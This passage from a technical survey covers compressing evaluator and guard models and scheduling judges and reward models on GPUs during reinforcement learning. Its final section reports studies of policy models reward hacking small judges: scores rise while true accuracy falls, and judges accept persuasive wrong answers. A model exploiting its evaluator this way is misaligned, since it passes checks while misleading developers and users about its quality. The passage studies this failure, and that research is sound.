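| 2 layers removed | 0.240 | 0.209 |
| 4 layers removed | 0.264 | 0.202 |
| 6 layers removed | 0.201 | 0.181 |

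The distilled metric tolerates quantization fairly well, though 4-bit quantization degrades it more when it scores without references than with them. Peak memory falls only from 1.8 GB to 1.4 GB. About 190 million of the student's 278 million parameters are in its embedding table, which holds one vector per token of a large multilingual vocabulary, and these two methods normally leave that table unchanged.

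Pruning hurt the student, xCOMET-lite, far more than xCOMET-XXL. Removing a sixth of the layers lowered τ with references by 4% for xCOMET-XXL (eight of 48 layers) and by 38% for xCOMET-lite (two of 12). The pruned students did worse than an unpruned student that Larionov and colleagues trained only on human ratings (0.298), so the loss from pruning was larger than the gain from distillation. When references were available, removing four layers did less damage than removing two, which suggests that the retraining gave erratic results.

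### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, from 2.8 GB to 440 MB

Fedorov and colleagues combined all three methods in a guard model, a judge that labels a user's prompt or another model's response as safe or unsafe and lists the violated categories. They wanted it to run on a phone, where memory is often the main limit. They started with Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model.

| Step | Parameters | Size |
|---|---|---|
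| Llama 3.2 1B at 16 bits | 1.50 billion | 2.8 GB |
| 16 layers cut to 12, MLP width cut from 8,192 to 6,400 | 1.12 billion | 2.1 GB |
| Linear layers quantized to 4 bits | 1.12 billion | 0.9 GB |
| Embedding table quantized to 4 bits | 1.12 billion | 0.5 GB |
| Output tokens cut from 128,000 to 20 | 0.86 billion | 0.44 GB |

To choose what to cut, Fedorov and colleagues ran a few thousand batches of 256 examples through the network. They measured how similar each layer's output was to its input and removed the layers that changed their input least. They also measured the average squared activation of each neuron in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately, and removed the least active neurons.

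The linear layers used quantization-aware training, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The embedding table made up 23% of the pruned model's weights, and rounding it to 4 bits without training barely affected accuracy. The same step might save memory in xCOMET-lite, where the table is a much larger share of the model.

The 20 remaining output tokens are "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, and four tokens for formatting and ending the verdict. Removing the others shrank the output layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000, with no effect on verdicts that use only those 20.

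Quantization contributes most of the saving, making the model about 4 times smaller. Removing layers and neurons reduces the size by a further factor of 1.33, and removing output tokens by about 1.3. Together these steps make the model about seven times smaller, but part of that reduction only offsets the phone software's need to store the embedding table twice. Llama 3.2 1B normally has 1.2 billion parameters because it uses the same table for its output layer, which the phone software cannot do. Compared with the 16-bit model storing the table once, the final model is between five and six times smaller.

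Distillation restored quality lost to pruning. Fedorov and colleagues trained the compressed model to match the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter guard model (called Llama Guard 2 in their introduction and Llama Guard 3 in their methods section). This raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe texts that the model flags.

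The table compares the compressed model with Llama Guard 3-1B, which Meta trained from the same language model without compressing it. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that a model flags as unsafe.

| Language | F1, 1B | F1, compressed | False positives, 1B | False positives, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
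| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed model's F1 is equal or better in five of the eight non-English languages, but their figures show four: Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. In Italian, both measures are identical to three decimals, which may be a copying error.

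False positives are a bigger problem. Outside English, the compressed model's false positive rate is unchanged in two languages and higher in six, and the average rises from 8.1% to 10.9%. In French, it flags safe texts six times as often.

Even the small gain in English, 0.5 points, doesn't show that compression does no harm. It is less than the 1.3 points that distillation added, so a full-size model trained with the same teacher might well do better.

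On a Motorola Razr phone, the compressed model generates at least 30 tokens per second and produces its first token within 2.5 seconds. A wait of up to 2.5 seconds may be too long for a chat application. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) instead distills Llama Guard 3 into small classifiers that run on a CPU.

### Why pruning worked before distillation and failed after it

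Fedorov and colleagues removed a quarter of their model's layers and got a usable judge, while xCOMET-lite failed after losing a sixth. The most likely reason is the training that followed the cuts. Fedorov and colleagues trained the pruned network against its teacher, so distillation taught it the task while repairing the damage from pruning. Larionov and colleagues pruned xCOMET-lite after distilling it on 14 million examples, then retrained only a few of its parameters on at most about 150,000 human ratings, without the teacher's scores.

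Light retraining was enough for xCOMET-XXL, so size probably matters too. A network with 48 layers may have several that do similar work, so it can lose some more easily than a network with 12. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) tested puzzle-solving networks, two of which have only 5 and 7 million parameters. They still worked after quantization, but after 25% structured pruning they solved no puzzles, although the maze solver still got 86% of individual cells right.

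The two evaluators also do different jobs, and telling safe texts from unsafe ones may need a smaller network than grading translations finely enough to rank them. Fedorov and colleagues also measured which layers mattered least, whereas Larionov and colleagues applied a rule of thumb from much larger models.

Retraining the pruned xCOMET-lite on the teacher's 14 million scores would distinguish between these explanations. Larionov and colleagues did not try this, so their finding that pruning is incompatible with the distilled metric may hold only when the pruned model is lightly retrained.

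### Experiments on the order of steps

Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj (*A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*, 2025) tested all six orders of the three methods on a general 3-billion-parameter language model. They pruned 30% of the MLP neurons, distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher and quantized to 4-bit NF4. NF4 weights cannot be trained directly, so when another step followed quantization, they converted the weights back to 16 bits and quantized again at the end. G-Eval is a judge's rating of the model's answers, from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

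| Order | G-Eval | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.830 | 3.4 |
| Prune, distill, quantize | 0.733 | 5.0 |
| Distill, prune, quantize | 0.644 | 5.6 |
| Prune, quantize, distill | 0.610 | 5.6 |
| Distill, quantize, prune | 0.146 | 53.4 |
| Quantize, distill, prune | 0.080 | 24.1 |
| Quantize, prune, distill | 0.060 | 34.5 |

Fedorov and colleagues broadly followed the best order, but it does not consistently beat distilling first. The model that was distilled first followed its prompts better (0.48 against 0.30).

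Chhawri and colleagues attribute the three collapses to early quantization. But the order "prune, quantize, distill" also quantizes early and did not collapse. The orders that failed all prune a model after quantizing it. This pattern is also hard to explain, because the quantized model had a perplexity of only 4.0 by itself, and converting its weights back to 16 bits should not change what they compute. A software error could be responsible.

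Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied pruning and quantization more carefully in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* and found no fixed best order. They propose applying the less damaging method first, because each method makes its choices by examining the model it receives. For example, a layer-pruning method looks for the least important layers, and heavy quantization beforehand can cause it to remove the wrong ones.

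In one experiment, 5% of a language model was pruned either before or after quantization. With quantization to 6 bits or more, the structured pruning method removed the same parts in either order, so the results were identical. At 4 bits, quantizing first gave a perplexity 9.4 higher than pruning first. With a method that removes single weights, the difference was 49.9. When pruning is heavy and quantization mild, quantizing first does better, although the advantage is often marginal for language models.

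The results of both studies support pruning first and quantizing last for an evaluator with moderate pruning and 4-bit weights. However, neither study tested an evaluator, and perplexity may not reflect how many of an evaluator's decisions compression would change.

### Other pruned guard models

More recent guard models also combine pruning with substantial retraining. IBM made *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, released in 2025, by removing about 30% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter guard model, alternating between pruning and retraining on the original training data. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports a speedup of 1.4 times "without any loss in accuracy".

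IBM's model cards show a small overall loss from pruning. The overall F1 on harmful content fell from 0.80 to 0.784. For detecting claims that a source text does not support, the average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.84. AUC is the probability that an evaluator rates a random bad example as riskier than a random good one. The loss can be larger on individual tests. On ToolACE, a test of faulty function calls, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

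Meta pruned much more drastically to make *Llama Guard 4 12B*, also from 2025. It started with Llama 4 Scout, which has about 109 billion parameters. In many of Scout's layers, a router sends each token to one of 16 "expert" networks, and a shared expert processes every token. Meta removed the routers and all 16 routed experts, kept the shared expert, and trained the remaining 12 billion parameters on safety data. Since Scout uses only about 17 billion parameters for any one token, this saves far more memory than computation.

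On Meta's own English tests, Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of unsafe responses, 4 points more than Llama Guard 3-8B, and its false positive rate is 3 points lower, at 11%. In other languages it catches 43%, 2 points less than Llama Guard 3-8B. Meta does not compare Llama Guard 4 with an unpruned Scout trained on the same data, so it is unknown how removing the experts affected accuracy.

A developer can also remove a guard model's later layers. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, kept the layers up to an intermediate one and trained a linear classifier on its output. The last layers of a language model mostly prepare the next-token prediction, which a classifier does not need. With Llama Guard 3 1B as the base, the classifier has 2,049 trainable parameters. It beat the complete guard model after training on 15 examples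 and eventually reached an F1 of 0.96.

The comparison favors the pruned models, though. Sawtell and colleagues took all the safe examples from one dataset and all the unsafe ones from another, so the classifier could partly learn to recognize the source. The full guard models were not trained on either dataset for this task. Using a general language model with 0.5 billion parameters as the base worked almost as well (0.95), so the gain probably comes more from training on matching data than from pruning a guard model.

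The same idea might work for reward models. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts human preferences from features inside a single layer of a language model. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which has 26 layers, layer 13 gave the best average accuracy. A developer who used only that layer's features could remove the 13 layers above it and save about half of the layers' computation. In the 9-billion-parameter version, layer 31 of 42 was the best of the three layers tested, so removing the layers above it would save only about a quarter.

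## Running judges alongside large models

How much a compressed evaluator speeds up reinforcement learning depends on what the other models in the system are doing at the same time.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In RLHF with PPO, each step has three stages. First, the policy model generates responses to a batch of prompts. Next, three other models process the responses. The reward model scores them, a critic estimates how much reward to expect at each point in a response, and a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the original policy model, shows how far the policy model has drifted. Finally, PPO updates the policy model and the critic. Many developers now use GRPO, which drops the critic and compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

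Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *HybridFlow* that the reward model and the reference model need only their weights in GPU memory, because they are not trained. The policy model and the critic also need gradients and optimizer state. With 16-bit weights and 32-bit values for everything else, this typically takes 18 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 12 for the optimizer. A policy model with 8 billion parameters then takes 144 GB during an update, while a reward model of the same size takes 16 GB.

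Generation takes most of the training time. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy model with GRPO on 32 GPUs in *RollPacker*, using a 7-billion-parameter judge. Generation took 71% of each step, scoring 7% and the update 22%. Even a judge that took no time would have shortened the step by only 7%. In a setup like this, a smaller judge helps mainly by freeing GPUs for generation and training.

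Many GPUs sit idle during generation because a few responses are much longer than the rest. In the RollPacker experiments, three quarters of the responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that an 8-billion-parameter model spent 46 to 82% of its generation time on the last unfinished response in the batch. The update can't start until that response has a score.

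### Three ways to spread a judge over several GPUs

Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on each GPU and divides the inputs among them. Four GPUs, each holding a copy of an 8-billion-parameter judge, could score 256 responses each from a set of 1,024. This roughly quadruples the number of responses scored per second, but each response takes as long as it would on a single GPU, and the whole judge has to fit on one GPU.

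Tensor parallelism splits every layer across GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter judge has 140 GB of weights at 16 bits, so each of four GPUs holds 35 GB. The GPUs have to combine their partial results in each layer, which requires fast connections between them.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers across GPUs. If the same judge has 80 layers, one pair of GPUs could hold layers 1 to 40 and another pair layers 41 to 80. While the second pair finishes one group of responses, the first pair starts on the next. This works well for a reward model with a steady supply of responses, but less well for a judge that writes long verdicts, because the judge can't start a token until the previous one has passed through all 80 layers.

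The best way to split a model across GPUs depends on how many texts it is processing at once. When Zhao and colleagues had their 8-billion-parameter model write a single response, splitting it over eight GPUs instead of two reduced the time per token from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds. With 128 responses, the same change increased the time per token from 24.4 to 30.9 milliseconds, because communication between the GPUs took more time than the split saved.

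### Separate or shared GPUs

A judge with its own GPUs can score while other GPUs generate, but its GPUs are idle for much of each step. If the models share all the GPUs and take turns, each stage can use the whole cluster, but the system may have to move models in and out of GPU memory.

Sheng and colleagues compared these placements on up to 128 GPUs with 80 GB each. When all four models were the same size, sharing was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. With 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, separating them was faster, with 64 GPUs for the policy model, 32 for the critic and 16 each for the reference and reward models. A large evaluator did not always need its own GPUs. With a 13-billion-parameter policy model and a 70-billion-parameter reward model and critic, sharing was on average 44.8% faster than the alternatives on up to 64 GPUs. On 128 GPUs, the best placement kept the reward model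 with the policy model and gave only the critic separate GPUs.

These experiments probably make sharing look better than it is today. To keep the comparison fair, Sheng and colleagues fixed every response at 1,024 tokens, so no GPU had to wait for a longer one to finish. Their reward model also processed each response in a single pass, whereas many current judges write out their reasoning.

Current systems often use asynchronous scoring, which sends each response to the evaluator as soon as it is complete. HybridFlow's open-source version, verl, can do this with rules, reward models or judges, according to its *Reward Loop* documentation. *Async Reward for Diffusion Training*, a guide from the related project VeRL-Omni, notes that this saves time only if enough generation remains to overlap with the scoring. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports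 that a training step took 313 seconds with simple rules as the evaluator. A 35-billion-parameter judge added about 250 seconds (79.9%) when it started after generation, and 136 seconds with asynchronous scoring.

Reserving GPUs for a judge can waste most of their capacity. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave four of 32 GPUs to a 7-billion-parameter judge, which used only 7.4% of their capacity. They then moved the judge to a serverless pool, which starts copies of a model when requests arrive and frees the GPUs afterwards. In that test, utilization rose from 6% to 88%, and the time to generate and score responses fell by half.

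A shared service can save more by postponing work. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *DistRS* that no scoring requests arrived during about half of each step. Training waits for the complete batch, so only the last request is urgent. Delaying the others reduced the number of GPUs the service needed by a factor of up to 3.79. Their evaluator compiled and ran code, so a judge might benefit less. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue, however, in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* that judges are often specific to one training job and therefore hard to share. This matters less for an unmodified language model that receives its criteria in the prompt, like the 30-billion-parameter judge in redai-infra's *Generative Reward Model (GenRM) Example*.

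The judge can also share GPUs with the policy model and run at the same time. RollPacker does this by keeping most of the judge's layers in ordinary computer memory and copying each one to the GPU just before the judge needs it. For a 7-billion-parameter policy model, RollPacker's changes to scoring raised the total speedup over verl from 1.30 to 2.01 times. Those changes also included shorter time limits for testing code, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from running the judge this way.

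When an agent operates a computer, its policy model has to wait while the computer carries out each action. *SeekJudge* (2026) uses this time to process the screenshots so far, so only the judge's final stage has to wait for the agent to finish.

Some systems also let generation continue during the update. This normally requires separate GPUs, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) blocks such runs on shared ones. In *Relax* (2026), the approach was 1.76 times as fast as sharing GPUs for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.00 times as fast for a 30-billion-parameter model. But when the smaller model had to write every response with its latest weights, the speedup was only 1.12 times, so most of its gain came from training on slightly outdated responses.

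### OPPO: reading a response while the policy model writes it

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, reduce waiting in PPO in two ways. The first is to let the reward model start reading before a response is complete. For a response of 1,500 tokens in chunks of 500, the process is:

1. The policy model writes tokens 1 to 500.
2. The policy model writes tokens 501 to 1,000. Meanwhile, the reward model reads the first chunk and stores its intermediate results.
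3. The policy model writes tokens 1,001 to 1,500, and the reward model reads the second chunk.
4. The reward model reads the last chunk and scores the whole response.

When the policy model finishes, the reward model has 500 tokens left to read instead of 1,500. In tests, chunks of about 500 tokens worked best. With chunks of 100, the GPUs spent too much time switching between tasks, and with chunks of 1,000 or more, the two models' work overlapped less.

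Streaming requires a reward model that processes text from left to right, as most large language models do. In an encoder such as ModernBERT, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues used for Weaver's student, each token's vector also depends on the tokens after it, so the model would have to reprocess the text from the beginning with every new chunk. Small encoders are usually so fast that they would gain little from streaming.

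OPPO's other technique is to carry unfinished responses over to the next step. If the batch size is 112, the policy model might start 120 responses. The update begins as soon as 112 are complete, and the policy model continues the other eight in the next step. Yan and colleagues write that OPPO starts more extra responses while the average reward is rising and fewer once it levels off. Their pseudocode does the opposite, probably by mistake.

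Yan and colleagues report that OPPO makes training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast. In the standard setup, seven GPUs handled generation and training, and one ran the 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows how many minutes two policy models needed to reach the same reward on questions from Stack Exchange.

| Policy model | Standard PPO | Streaming only | Carrying over only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
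| 7 billion | 4,200 | 3,500 | 2,700 | 2,300 |
| 3 billion | 13,000 | 10,000 | 6,300 | 5,200 |

Carrying responses over helps more than streaming does. The largest speedup, 2.8 times, comes from the GSM8K mathematics problems, where rules replaced the reward model, so streaming to a reward model contributed nothing. (Another passage gives 2.35 for what seems to be the same experiment.) The baseline, the popular library TRL, is also fairly slow. In a separate comparison, OPPO took 100 seconds per step, compared with 110 for AReaL, which trains on outdated responses, and 120 and 125 for two versions of verl.

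### Why streaming is safe and carrying over may not be

In simplified form, the direction of the policy update is

update = (1/B) Σ_i A(y_i) ∇ log π(y_i | x_i)

where B is the number of responses in the batch, π(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the policy model gives to response y_i for prompt x_i, and ∇ log π is the change in weights that would raise this probability fastest. A(y_i) is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected.

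Streaming leaves all of these unchanged. The policy model generates the same tokens with the same weights, and the reward model processes the whole response before scoring it. The sum includes no partial responses. The update is therefore the same as without streaming, apart from possible rounding differences.

Carrying responses over can change the update in two ways. The policy model generates the start of a carried-over response with old weights and the rest with new ones, so the response is not a sample from any single version of the model. Each batch is also made up of the responses that finished first, so short responses reach the update sooner.

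Late responses seem to have had little effect in these experiments. About 78% of the responses entered the update on time, 20% were one step late, and 1.3% were two or three steps late. On average across five benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model was 0.5 points more accurate when trained with OPPO than with TRL, and the 7-billion-parameter model was equally accurate with both. But in another test by Yan and colleagues, training on responses that were five steps old slowed learning and lowered the final quality.

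RollPacker avoids mixing weights by stopping prompts with long responses and restarting them in a later round. In its short rounds, it starts ten responses per prompt and keeps the first eight to finish. Gao and colleagues argue that this only changes the order of the training samples, but discarding the two slowest responses also favors short ones. Even so, the policy models learned as well as with verl.

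### A budget for eight GPUs

Suppose a developer has one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs and trains an 8-billion-parameter policy model with GRPO. During the update, the policy model and its reference model need 160 GB plus working memory, which fits comfortably on six GPUs. Each step produces 1,024 responses. For each response, the judge reads 1,500 tokens, including the prompt, and writes a one-token verdict.

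A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 70-billion-parameter judge needs 1,024 × 1,500 × 140 billion, or about 2.15 × 10^17, operations per step. The times below assume each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

| Evaluator | Weights | GPUs reserved | GPUs left | Scoring time on reserved GPUs | Scoring time on all eight |
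|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | 6 | 4.5 minutes | 67 seconds |
| 70 billion, 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 | 7 | 9 minutes | 67 seconds |
| 0.4 billion, 16 bits | 0.8 GB | 0 | 8 | 3 seconds, on one shared GPU | under 1 second |

Quantizing the large judge frees a GPU but doubles the scoring time, because 4-bit weights don't reduce the number of calculations and one GPU now does the work that two used to share. With asynchronous scoring, the slower judge causes no delay if generation takes much longer than nine minutes, but if generation takes five minutes, the policy model will have to wait for the judge.

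When the models take turns on all eight GPUs, the two versions of the large judge are equally fast. The 16-bit version takes up 17.5 GB on each GPU, so the system might have to move it out of memory between turns. The 4-bit version takes up only 4.4 GB and could probably stay in memory.

The student takes almost no compute to run, so the policy model can use all eight GPUs. With six GPUs instead of eight, generation and training could take up to a third longer. The student may not need a GPU at all. Pulipaka and colleagues ran a reward model of about this size on a laptop's CPU. The median time per response was 336 milliseconds with ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained networks, compared with 602 milliseconds with standard PyTorch. At the faster speed, 1,024 responses would take about six minutes, though responses of 1,500 tokens would probably take longer than those in the test. These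 timings do not show whether the student's scores are good enough for training.

### When the judge writes out its reasoning

The budget changes a lot if the 70-billion-parameter judge writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict, because the judge caches intermediate values for every token it reads or writes until the verdict is complete. With the design of Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 1.8 GB for a verdict of 5,500 tokens including the input. Two GPUs holding the 16-bit judge have 20 GB left, enough for 11 verdicts at a time, while one GPU holding the 4-bit judge has 45 GB left, enough for 24.

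Generation speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights and the cache. At 3 terabytes per second, the 16-bit judge would need about 2.7 hours for all 1,024 verdicts, and the 4-bit judge about 1.1 hours on half as many GPUs. Quantization therefore slows the one-token judge in this budget but makes the reasoning judge more than twice as fast.

Sharing also becomes more attractive. On all eight GPUs, the 16-bit judge would have 500 GB for its cache and could work on 277 verdicts at once. It would finish in about six minutes, plus the time the GPUs spend communicating.

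Tencent's experience is similar. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Core*, report that swapping a 32-billion-parameter model into or out of GPU memory takes 30 to 60 seconds, which matters little when generation and training take tens of minutes. Swapping becomes a problem when the algorithm discards prompts that are too easy or too hard and samples new ones, because every extra round requires more swaps. G-Core therefore gives the policy model and the judge separate GPUs during generation and scoring, and uses all the GPUs for training. It adjusts the split during the run because responses and verdicts tend to change in length as the policy model learns.

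*Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* extends this with a system called PivotRL. At the start of a step, most GPUs generate responses. As these finish, PivotRL moves GPUs one group at a time to the judge, then to training, and then back to generation. It keeps copies of both models in the cluster's ordinary memory, so a GPU can change roles in about one to nine seconds.

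Zhao and colleagues tested PivotRL on up to 128 GPUs with responses of up to 15,000 tokens and verdicts of up to 20,000. It was 1.81 to 2.05 times as fast as taking turns and 1.50 to 1.95 times as fast as a fixed division of the GPUs. In one run, the policy model reached the same reward in about 30 hours instead of more than 50. A much simpler rule, which only lends idle training GPUs in equal shares to the policy model and the judge, was 1.27 and 1.55 times as fast as the fixed division in two tests.

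Better scheduling can't reduce the computation that scoring requires. When the judge was much larger than the policy model in *WeChat-YATT* (2025), scoring became the main bottleneck even though the models shared all the GPUs. A smaller judge would help in that case, as would a student that outputs its score in one token, like Z-Reward's.

### Rejecting weak answers early

After training, an evaluator can stop weak answers before the policy model finishes them. This also reduces the computation needed for generation, which distilling Weaver left unchanged.

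*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) studies early rejection with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the complete answer. In the usual search, the policy model might write 16 versions of the next step. The reward model scores them, and the policy model writes four continuations of each of the best four. With early rejection, the reward model scores the 16 versions after their first 64 tokens, and the policy model completes only the best four.

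If a step has 200 tokens, the usual search generates 16 × 200 = 3,200 tokens. Early rejection generates 16 × 64 + 4 × 136 = 1,568, or about half as many. The evaluator also processes less text.

The risk is that the best version starts badly. If each token contributes independently to the score, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is √(τ/L), which is 0.57 for 64 tokens out of 200. Cheshmi and colleagues measured higher correlations of about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. They also prove a bound for N versions:

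P(rejecting the best version) ≤ (N − 1) e^(−Δ² / 4σ²)

Here Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best version and any other, and σ is the size of the noise. With 16 versions and a gap of 6σ, the risk is at most 0.2%. With a gap of 2σ, the formula gives a bound of 5.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is useful only when the best version is well ahead.

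Cheshmi and colleagues report that early rejection reduces computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7-billion-parameter evaluator and 1.5 to 4 with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without lowering accuracy. Their detailed results are less favorable. The table shows percent accuracy on SAT mathematics questions for two 3-billion-parameter policy models, with 16 versions per step.

| Policy model and evaluator | No rejection | After 32 tokens | After 64 | After 128 | Compute reduction at 64 |
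|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion | 39.6 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 3.6 times |
| Llama, 1.5 billion | 42.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 2.2 times |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 4.7 times |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 44.5 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 1.6 times |

Early rejection lowered Llama's accuracy in every case, though after 64 tokens the loss was less than a point. It raised Qwen's accuracy in most cases. The test has only 220 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

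Some of the savings are also too large to come from early rejection alone. If a quarter of the versions survive, rejecting the others early can't reduce the work on a step by more than a factor of four. The rest may come from shorter solutions. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that weak versions from Qwen tend to ramble, so removing them saves more than the tokens of one step.

The larger evaluator often gives a larger reduction in computation, probably because each evaluation avoided would have used more. But with Qwen and rejection after 64 tokens, the search still used about 20% less computation in total with the 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator than with the 7-billion one, at almost the same accuracy.

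Cheshmi and colleagues tested only mathematics. They warn that early scores may be misleading for tasks such as creative writing or code with backtracking, where a weak start can still lead to a good result.

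## How small judges fail under optimization and on new inputs

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling search for responses that an evaluator scores highly. Some of these responses are good, and others score highly because the evaluator makes an error in their favor. As the search goes on, errors account for more of the gain in score. Eventually the score may keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a policy model learns to exploit an evaluator's errors, researchers also call it reward hacking.

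### Over-optimization and the size of the evaluator

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy model against each small reward model and tracked the policy's gold score.

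The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N it followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original policy model. For best-of-N, this divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The peak is at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β). Suppose a small reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, or about 150 samples. If a larger reward model has a β of 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to about 1,400 samples. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d), and only β changed noticeably with the reward model's size.

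Larger reward models gave better gold scores overall, but they did not need less data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy model gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. Penalizing the policy model for drifting from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early.

Random errors explain only part of this. If an evaluator's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then

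expected true gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the judge's error has a variance of 0.5, a response that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average. Under this formula, a higher score still always means higher expected quality, so the fall in the gold score must have another cause, such as errors that grow as responses become more unusual.

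More recent experiments with small judges are less encouraging, because quality sometimes never rises. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policy models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results on new problems for the smaller policy model, which solved 33% of them before training.

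| Judge | Solved after 150 steps | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 60% | 88% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21% | 59% | 94% |

The larger judge did less damage within each family, but not always across families. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did more damage than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The policy models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which could have affected this comparison.

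Wang repeated the training with a reward for truly correct answers. The smaller policy model stayed at 32%, so the judges caused its drops to 9% and 2%, but not its failure to improve. For the larger policy model, correct rewards raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 points.

The errors the judges accepted look ordinary. The strongest judge accepted a solution in which the policy model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

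Using more judges may not help much. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts, with reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, and judges with up to 14 billion parameters accepted them too. Quantization could worsen the problem, since it made some small reward models more likely to prefer persuasive wrong answers.

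### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a small judge harder to exploit, using a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained on the results. The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores, while the reasoning judges also learned the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. Three policy models with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

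The judges behaved very differently in training, although they agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3.

Every policy model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's score fell. With a larger judge, the gold judge's score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge grading criteria written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, above that of the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but the policy models still hacked it. So agreement on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how well a judge resists reward hacking in training.

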